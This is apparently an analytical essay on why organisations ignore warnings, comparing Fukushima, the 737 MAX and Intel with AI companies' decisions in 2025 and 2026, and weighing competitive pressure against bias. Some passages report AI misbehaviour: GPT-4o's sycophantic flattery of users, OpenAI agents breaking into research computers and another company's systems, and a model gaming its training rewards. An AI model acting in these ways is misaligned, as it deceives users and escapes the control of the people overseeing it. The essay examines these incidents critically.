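On 11 March 2011 a tsunami hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant's main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the water rose to about 15 metres. The flood knocked out nearly all the emergency power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

TEPCO had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2002 a government earthquake research body forecast that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and 6% for any particular stretch, but later rated its confidence in the forecast as fairly low. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used the forecast to calculate that a tsunami at the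 plant could reach 15.7 metres.

TEPCO's engineers presented the estimate in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and he learned that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. On 31 July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast before TEPCO did anything. One of the engineers later testified that he had not expected the decision and felt the strength go out of him.

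The message got weaker as it moved up the company. In February 2009 a manager told a meeting attended by the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. This was true, but it did not reveal that the company had made such a calculation itself. The nuclear regulator received the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. TEPCO's reform task force conceded in 2012 that the company had feared that admitting the need for new safety measures would lead to demands to shut its plants. This fear made the company reluctant to give outsiders bad news that its own engineers had reported properly.

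Muto responded to the estimate by asking for more study, so his decision only partly fits the deaf effect. Further study is a reasonable response to a disputed forecast if someone also sets a deadline and arranges protection in the meantime. TEPCO arranged no extra protection at Fukushima Daiichi while it waited. The operator of Tokai No. 2, a plant farther down the coast, raised the wall around its seawater pumps in response to a different estimate, which the local prefecture published in 2007. The work was nearly finished when the tsunami came. One pump flooded, but the plant kept enough emergency power to cool its reactor.

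The inquiries disagreed about how much blame TEPCO deserved, and so did the courts. The commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. A government committee also criticized TEPCO, mainly for a lack of urgency and imagination about large tsunamis. TEPCO's own inquiry defended the company and described the 15.7-metre figure as a trial calculation based on a hypothetical earthquake.

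| Court | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 | Acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence | The forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Found the state not liable for failing to order protection | A sea wall designed for the estimate would probably not have kept out the real tsunami |
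| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholders' suit | The forecast was credible, and waterproofing important rooms would probably have prevented the disaster |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final | They could not have recognized a realistic prospect of so high a tsunami |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Overturned the award of 13.3 trillion yen | The executives did not have firm enough grounds to foresee the danger |

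The courts were applying different laws, and a criminal conviction needs stronger proof than a civil award. They also considered different precautions. In the stopping rule, p > C/L, the cost C depends on the action leaders are asked to take. Suppose protection would have cost 50 billion yen and avoided a loss of 13.3 trillion. It would then have been worth buying if the chance of such a tsunami was above 0.4%. Even someone who gave the 6% forecast only a one in ten chance of being right would have put the risk at 0.6% over 30 years.

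Stopping the plant until the wall was ready is much harder to justify. If it would have cost 1 trillion yen, mostly for replacement electricity, the threshold is 7.5%, but the forecast implied a chance of less than 1% over the four years of construction. So one court can reasonably find that executives did not have to shut the plant, and another that they should have waterproofed some rooms. The Supreme Court's reasoning in 2022 concerned L, the loss avoided, because protection that fails avoids none. If the protection had a 50% chance of working, its threshold would rise to about 0.8%, and the doubter would no longer buy it.

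These calculations are rough, and nobody in 2008 knew what the disaster would cost. But they suggest that TEPCO was wrong to treat a huge project and further study as its only options, when cheaper protection was available.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a smaller decision of this kind in April 2025, over an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind most ChatGPT conversations. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

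OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released an update to its model. Automated tests generally looked good. The small group of users who were given the new version in an A/B test, which compares it with the old one, seemed to like it. However, some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update because of these subjective impressions alone, despite the good test results, and decided to release it.

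OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call".

The decision resembles the deaf effect, since the people who made it had the warning and went ahead. Two of the conditions Cuellar identified may also have been present. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it presumably saw little risk, and its review process did not formally allow an impression of a model's behaviour to block a release. But the warning was vague. The testers worried about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. Other staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model,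 but that research was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had most of the relevant information, but it was spread across different parts of the organisation, which is closer to structural secrecy than to the deaf effect.

OpenAI also gave the A/B test too much weight. People tend to like flattery, at least for a while, so a flattering model should do well in a short trial of whether users like it. A good result was likely whether or not the model was sycophantic, so it was hardly a reason to discount the testers. The update had also made the problem worse in training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

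Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is only impressions and the A/B tests look good. This shifts some of the burden of proof towards showing that a model is safe. Quickly withdrawing the new version was a change of course, but an easy one, because the old version was ready and the harm had become public within two days.

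### Dividing up the Preparedness team

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 is partly about words. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but the Financial Times reported that responsibility for biological risks, cyber risks and other subjects had passed to senior staff in existing teams. As Constantin points out, OpenAI does not contest that arrangement. It says the team still exists because the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

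Constantin objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture", which is the condition for structural secrecy. A model that is slightly worrying in each of three areas may be very worrying overall, for instance if it can find security flaws and also speed up its own development. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could put those results together, but both depend on what the specialists choose to report to them. On the other hand, specialists who work alongside researchers may hear of trouble sooner than a separate team would. The old arrangement did not ensure that warnings would be understood either, since the Preparedness team still existed when OpenAI missed the meaning of the agents' message board.

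### Three dismissals and a resignation

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publish what each researcher had done.

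The researchers replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still working out its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

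Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by human overseers. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

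Wang had access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have shared something the rules forbade while sincerely believing their jobs required it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear, and outsiders cannot settle that without seeing the policies and the messages. A company developing dangerous technology also has good reasons to control what information is shared outside it.

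The letter also claims more generally that the firings have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". That is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because employees who don't know which act got someone fired may avoid anything similar. But the letter doesn't quote any frightened colleague, and the people who wrote it have an obvious grievance. Better evidence would be the number of concerns staff raised internally before and after October, or an independent, anonymous survey. By the end of the month, twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

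The researchers also write that they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the firings. If they are right, fear probably does not explain the failure to pass on what a team saw in late May 2026, and structural secrecy or a simple misjudgment is more likely.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public in an essay for The Atlantic two days after the firings. He had worked there for three and a half years and, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), had written the safety reports for 12 launches. He argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer works when errors may be catastrophic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues try to make good choices, but that the company sprints between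 launches and fails to take enough care.

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that no single mistake leads to disaster. TEPCO's record suggests that nuclear companies do not always manage this. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Robinson complains about pace and care, but in the published excerpts he does not describe a particular suppressed warning, so his departure is weak evidence for any of the three failures. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so the company did act on at least one warning.

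### Staff who speak out in public

Employees of AI companies criticize their employers in public far more than engineers did in the classic cases. The public learned of Roger Boisjoly's written warnings about the shuttle's seals only after the loss of Challenger, and of TEPCO's estimate only months after the tsunami. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). KFGO reported that in one week of February 2026, a researcher quit over ChatGPT's advertising, an engineer posted about an "existential threat", and a safety executive lost her job after opposing AI erotica. OpenAI said it had fired her for sex discrimination, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

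The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that the three researchers had often posted about AI safety in the weeks before their dismissal. Open concern was not limited to a few employees, since 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition on pacing AI development. AI researchers can usually find another job easily, and many took up the work because they worried about its dangers. These two facts probably make them more outspoken than an engineer at a rocket contractor in the 1980s.

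This is good evidence against a general climate of silence, but weaker evidence about particular warnings. Most of the public criticism concerns a company's priorities or speed, which employees can discuss without revealing secrets. OpenAI's staff did not tell anyone outside the company about the agents' message board until August 2026, after the attack. Employees who do speak often wait until they leave, when they can no longer see what happens next. By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI were still there, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher quoted by Fortune (2024).

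Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. It dropped the condition after journalists exposed it. Some people may have stayed silent because of the threat, so a count of those who spoke out could miss others who had criticisms.

Outspoken staff reduce the risk that bad news stays hidden, but they cannot make leaders act on it. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities "for quite some time", so its leaders had evidently heard him. They may have ignored him, or they may have weighed his objections against the danger of falling behind their rivals and decided that he was wrong.

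## Competition as a rival explanation

Leaders with sound judgment may also fully understand a warning and carry on because stopping alone would badly set back their company without making the world safer. On this account, a rival would soon build much the same model if they stopped.

### Two companies and one warning

Suppose two companies receive the same warning, and each must choose whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the first number is what company A gets and the second is what company B gets.

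| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

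Now suppose that continuing also risks an accident that would hurt the company itself, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. If the expected loss is 1.5, the payoff from continuing falls from 4 to 2.5 when the rival pauses, and from 2 to 0.5 when the rival continues. Pausing still yields 3 and 1 in those cases, so it is now the better choice in both. Pausing becomes better once the expected loss exceeds 1, because without the accident risk, continuing yields 1 more than pausing whatever the rival does.

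Losses that fall on outsiders do not have this effect. If each company that continued imposed an expected loss of 10 on the public, every number in the table would stay the same and both companies would still continue. A law that made companies pay for a fifth of that harm would add 2 to their own losses, and pausing would become their best choice.

The leaders still have to estimate their own accident loss. If it is 1.5 and they believe it is 0.5, they will continue and sincerely say that competition left them no choice. So evidence of competitive pressure does not rule out bias.

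### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, competition and a poor estimate of danger seem to have combined. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, begins the story with Airbus's launch of the A320neo in December 2010. The plane's new engines promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month after the launch, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably answer with an entirely new plane towards the end of the decade.

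In the spring of 2011, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, reportedly called his counterpart at Boeing to say that he was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing dropped its plan for a new plane and decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. By August, five airlines had committed to buying 496 of the re-engined 737s.

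The larger engines made the plane more likely to pitch upwards in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reminded pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying. In late November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a fix might take "six weeks-ish". In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. It expected the fix by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after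 China, Britain and several other countries had already done so.

The FAA's estimate implied a fairly low risk of another crash in the months before the fix. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 plane-years of service. The 387 planes delivered by March 2019 would have accumulated about 226 plane-years in seven months, so the chance of another crash in that time was roughly 2%.

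Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each grounded MAX, and American $50,000. If other airlines lost about the same and Boeing had to compensate them all, grounding the fleet for those seven months would have cost Boeing about $5 billion. The crashes and their aftermath had cost it nearly $19 billion by January 2020. If a second crash would cost roughly that much, then under the stopping rule, p > C/L, grounding made financial sense only if the probability of a second crash was above about 26%. The FAA's figures implied a lower probability, so on those figures Boeing had a financial reason to keep the planes in the air.

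But those figures assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, when FAA guidance allowed four, and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing has found no record that it told the FAA. The plane's actual crash rate was also at least 28 times the predicted rate, with one crash in 17 months of service and a fleet that had grown to only about 240. At that rate, the chance of another crash before July was nearly 50%. One crash is weak evidence, and pilots had since received a warning, but even half that chance would have been close to the threshold.

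So competition better explains why Boeing built this plane than why the plane kept flying. The decision to keep flying made financial sense only if the danger was small, and the simulator result gave Boeing a reason to doubt that it was. That result may not have reached the right people, since the programme's chief engineer told the committee that he had learned of it only in 2020.

The FAA had no sales to lose to Airbus, yet it made the same choice. Its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, testified that nothing the agency learned after the first crash had raised serious red flags for him, because the design relied on pilots to step in. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". The committee blames regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If the committee is right, Boeing's incentives may have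 affected the FAA's decision too. But Bahrami's answer also shows a frame in which pilots were part of the safety system, so a crash was mainly a question of what the pilots did.

### What AI leaders said in the summer of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies petitioned the US government in "Pacing the Frontier" to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their stated reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

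*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300 (Fortune, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter, gives a rough count by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. By that count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

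The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign the petition. But his company endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that he said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had talked to the White House about the "need" to slow down. On a podcast released the same day as the petition, he said that the industry might have to pace itself so that society could prepare, and do so in a way that did not feel like "collusion among the frontier labs".

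Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but the signers describe something milder. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would rather continue while its rival pauses than join the pause. Someone who really wants everyone to slow down would value continuing alone at less than the 3 assigned to a joint pause, say 2.5. Their best choice is then to do whatever the rival does. Companies in this position mainly need to be confident that the others will stop too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would also need inspections and penalties, because each would break an agreement as soon as it could do so unnoticed.

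Signing requires little of a company, however, and the petition leaves the next step to the government. How companies respond to rules that would bind them all is a better test of their sincerity. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would have required outside audits. If competition is all that stops a company's leaders from being more careful, they should usually welcome a rule that also applies to their competitors, though they may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill.

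### China, and the law against agreements

The US government made much the same argument against a slowdown as the companies did, with China as the rival. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. He had put the American lead at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*.

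If he is right about the lead, a two-week pause would use up between 8% and 16% of it, while a six-month pause could use up all of it, so his argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. It also depends on a prediction about China that nobody has tested. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported in May that the two governments were discussing how to keep the most powerful models away from malicious groups. Those talks don't show that China would agree to slow down.

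American companies also face a legal obstacle to slowing down together. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to do so, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in public the same day. Six days later, four paying users of AI chatbots sued their companies, alleging an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The users object only to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that fear of antitrust law might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

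Meanwhile, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives company leaders a respectable reason not to do what they say they want.

### The company that paused anyway

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training while a rival continued, which supposedly no company could do. On Friday 14 August Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was nevertheless not slowing development broadly and maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI announced its pause the following Tuesday.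 In the two-company game, pausing while the other company continues scores 1, the worst result in the table.

One explanation is that OpenAI expected to lose more by continuing than by pausing. Its agents had broken into its own research computers and another company's. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If that is why it paused, the episode fits the theory, since a company with enough to lose from an accident should pause whatever its rival does.

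The pause was also less of a sacrifice than the example assumes, because it was short and covered only some of the work. Fortune reported that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training, and it had accepted other delays before any of the summer's incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on a model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, and around then it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic calls such decisions pacing within a company. It distinguishes them from pacing across the field, which it thinks needs government and industry to coordinate.

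The claim that no company can slow down alone is therefore false for pauses of a few weeks. It remains untested for a long halt to a whole programme, because no leading developer has tried one.

### Telling incentive from bias

Competition and bias often lead to the same decision, but they predict different things about what surrounds it.

| What to look for | If competition is the reason | If leaders misjudge the danger |
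|---|---|---|
| Leaders' private estimates of the danger | About as high as those of informed outsiders | Lower, on the same evidence |
| Cases where stopping costs almost nothing | They stop | They often carry on |
| A rival stops, or a law binds everyone | They stop too | They find another reason to continue |
| New evidence of danger, with rivals unchanged | They stop only if their own expected loss has grown enough | They explain it away |

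Private estimates of the risk are hard to obtain, but some people inside the companies have made theirs public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Axios quotes him as adding that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A belief that the danger is small plainly does not explain why people like Hubinger carry on. But he does not run the company, and its top executives may see the danger differently.

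Competition is a weaker explanation when heeding a warning would barely slow a company down. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after finding that agents were moving around the company's network. Stopping it would have lost them some hours of work and given rivals no meaningful advantage. Competition may have made everyone busier, but it can't have made stopping the test too damaging. NASA also had no rival racing it to the next launch when its managers declined to photograph Columbia's wing. Organizations evidently ignore warnings even without competitors, so competition cannot be the whole explanation for AI companies.

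The most informative event would change leaders' incentives without changing the evidence of danger. If a law made every developer wait for an outside review, leaders who had continued only because of competition would have no reason to resist it. Leaders who still sought exceptions would show that they either doubted the danger or expected to win the race and preferred racing to a joint pause. The second motive is also an incentive, but a less sympathetic one than the petition describes.

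### Why the argument persuades so easily

The competitive argument has real force, but leaders also have reasons to believe it that are unrelated to its merits. It lets them agree with their critics about the danger and still carry on as planned. It also lets them see a decision that may harm others as a necessity, which is more comfortable than seeing it as a choice. Schultze found that people who have started a course of action tend to judge information in its favour, and leaders with a company to run would probably show the same bias towards this argument.

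The competition argument is also hard to refute from inside the company because it is about rivals, not the model, and so applies equally to weak and strong warnings. Leaders who rely on it should therefore be able to say how bad a warning would have to be for them to stop regardless of what rivals did. In the example, they would stop if the company's own expected loss exceeded 1, or sooner if they cared about outsiders.

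The argument's weakest point is its prediction of how rivals will respond. Suppose company B can see what company A does. B continues if A continues, but pauses with probability q if A pauses. A gets 2 if it continues. If A pauses, it gets 3 if B also pauses and 1 if B doesn't, an average of 1 + 2q, so pausing is better when q is above one half. Leaders who assume that q is zero will never pause, so they will never find out whether their rivals would have paused too.

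Nobody knows what q is for the AI companies of 2026. Within four weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had called for a verifiable way to slow down together, and the heads of three rivals had endorsed Amodei's essay. The summer's incidents may have influenced them more than OpenAI's pause did, and a company that endorses slowing down may not do it. Still, these rivals say they want to stop together, so a leader who is certain they would refuse is claiming more than the evidence shows.

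## How far past failures predict what AI companies will do

Nobody at NASA, TEPCO or Boeing was training AI models, so forecasting what AI companies will do from those organizations' failures takes an argument. It has four premises:

1. Warnings about dangerous AI models will usually be ambiguous.
2. Leaders of other organizations have often mishandled ambiguous warnings.
3. AI companies resemble those organizations in the respects that matter.
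4. Nothing about AI companies offsets the resemblance.

If all four premises are true, leaders of AI companies will probably mishandle some warnings too. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. Even if one is false, the leaders might still fail for another reason, such as competition.

The events of 2026 support the first premise fairly well, because competent people could read most of the test results and odd logs in more than one way. The second premise is harder to establish than it looks to anyone who has read about the Challenger disaster.

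### Cases that people remember because they ended badly

Investigators usually open inquiries after disasters, and seldom after warnings that came to nothing. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their three disasters because they were so well documented, and that such cases cannot show how often the same dynamics end in failure.

Suppose a careful group of leaders and a careless group each receive 1,000 warnings, 50 of which point to a real danger.

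| | Careful leaders | Careless leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 50 | 50 |
| Dangers they stop in time | 45 | 5 |
| Disasters | 5 | 45 |
| Disasters in which leaders had carried on | 5 of 5 | 45 of 45 |

An investigator who studies only the disasters will find that leaders in both groups carried on despite the warnings every time. To tell the groups apart, the investigator would also have to count the warnings that leaders heeded. Those are hard to find, because a danger that someone removed in time looks much like one that never existed.

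Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, adds to the problem. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* points out that the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam at launch the year before Columbia did. Atlantis returned safely and NASA hardly investigated, but after Columbia was lost, investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. If Columbia had landed safely, few people would have heard of Rodney Rocha's request for pictures.

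Some evidence for the second premise doesn't depend on famous disasters. Kaplan watched managers argue before anyone knew the outcome, and Dillon and Tinsley found that people with experience of real space missions gave managers credit for luck. These studies show that a tendency exists, but not how often it leads to a bad decision.

The forecast may hold even if leaders rarely make mistakes. If they respond well to 95% of real warnings, and each case is independent, the chance that they mishandle at least one of 20 warnings is 64%. If they respond well to 99%, the chance is still 18%. Leaders with an excellent record could therefore be a serious risk if one mistake can be catastrophic.

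### What rocket launches show about learning

Researchers can avoid choosing cases by outcome if they study every attempt in an industry. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai did this for orbital rocket launches in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these, 426 (about 9%) failed. They estimated how a launch's chance of failure depended on the organization's earlier successes and failures.

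Organizations that had already failed were less likely to fail later than those with no failures on record. According to strategy+business, organizations kept 89% of the knowledge from a failure after a year, but only 34% of the knowledge from a success. Madsen and Desai inferred these figures from how quickly an old launch stopped affecting new ones, and did not test what anyone knew. If knowledge fades at the same rate every year, 79% and 12% would remain after two years. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), they found little significant learning from success but accepted that it might occur in other settings.

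If this carried over to AI, a company would learn little from a run of uneventful releases and a lot from a frightening incident. OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face would fit this pattern. However, a company can learn from a failure only if it survives and can work out what happened, and Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might allow neither.

The result itself is now in doubt. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier outcomes. Although the simulation included no learning, the usual statistical method found strong evidence of learning from failure.

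The method compares each outcome with the number of past successes and failures. Between one failure and the next, the number of successes rises while the number of past failures stays the same, and the failure always comes at the end. Each extra success therefore appears to raise the risk of failure. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so this effect has to be offset by each past failure appearing to lower the risk. A second fault made results look statistically significant in nearly half of the simulated tests, when only about 5% should have by chance.

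Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this method. They did not reanalyse the launch data, and note that additional controls can reduce or remove the fault. When they applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failed operation made another more likely. According to Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the judges who gave their paper a prize thought that qualitative studies are the better guide unless researchers correct the fault. Those qualitative studies mostly find that organizations seldom learn from failure.

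The launch study is therefore weak evidence that organizations learn from disasters. The simple count, in which about 91% of launches succeeded, is still valid, but it does not show how many of those launches went ahead despite a warning.

Rocket failures may also be unusually easy to learn from. *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, by Schulze, Barlow and Angus, notes that the quantitative evidence comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Rocket engineers can often find the part that broke, whereas Anthropic still had not found the root cause of the intrusions it disclosed in 2026, even though it knew exactly what its models had done.

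### How Intel gave up memory chips

Leaders do sometimes abandon a course they are deeply attached to. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968 to make computer memory chips, and in the early 1970s it had nearly the whole market. Its main product was the DRAM, a type of memory chip it had invented. Intel had long seen itself as "the DRAM company", according to *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (Burgelman, 1991), but it gave up DRAMs in 1985.

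Intel's leaders had been receiving warnings for years. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) reconstructs these warnings from company papers and interviews. In 1978, Intel's leaders discovered that Japanese chips had fewer defects than theirs. In 1980, IBM told them that Intel's yield, the share of chips that work, was far too low. The manager of Intel's Tokyo office kept reporting that Japanese factories had higher yields, but Eugene Flath, who ran chip production, later said that "nobody believed him, including me". When Intel's engineers visited Japanese plants from late 1983, they found yields of around 90%. Intel's average was 50% in mid-1984, even after doubling. Executives at National Semiconductor, a nearby company, had recognized the Japanese threat as early as 1977.

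Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment* tells the rest largely in the words of Andrew Grove, who ran Intel with Moore. Profits from microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculations, had been covering the losses on memory chips. In mid-1984 demand fell for nearly everything Intel made, and the losses began to hurt. After a year of argument, Grove asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them out. Moore said he would get Intel out of the memory business. Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out the door, come back and do it themselves.

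Getting others to agree took months. Managers objected that Intel perfected its manufacturing methods on memory chips and that customers wanted a full range of products. The head of the memory business could not accept the decision and took another job. His successor stopped research on new products but persuaded Grove to let his group finish one that neither of them intended to sell. When Intel's sales staff told the customers, most had already found other suppliers, and some remarked that Intel had taken a long time. Intel announced the decision to its staff on 10 October 1985, according to The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*. It finished leaving the memory market in mid-1986 and was profitable again a year later, three years after the slump began.

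Grove's story may be too neat. Lécuyer writes that Grove and Moore had already decided in November 1984, months before their famous conversation, not to manufacture Intel's newest memory chip, and had stopped investing in the technology. This is hard to reconcile with Grove's memory of approving more development afterwards. Lécuyer also summarizes Burgelman's view that middle managers had in effect made the choice in 1983 and 1984, by giving factory space to the more profitable microprocessors. Grove conceded that by the time of the decision, only one of Intel's eight chip plants was making memory chips.

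Intel's leaders had little left to give up, because DRAMs brought in only 5% of sales in 1984 and Intel was selling them at a loss. Rumelt adds in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that a profitable and growing microprocessor business made the choice easier. Most American competitors left the market in the same year. In terms of the stopping rule, p > C/L, the cost of stopping was low, and the evidence that DRAMs were failing was by then overwhelming.

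Selection by outcome affects this case too. Intel's exit is famous partly because its next microprocessor, the 386, was a huge success. If it had failed, business schools might teach the same decision as an example of panic.

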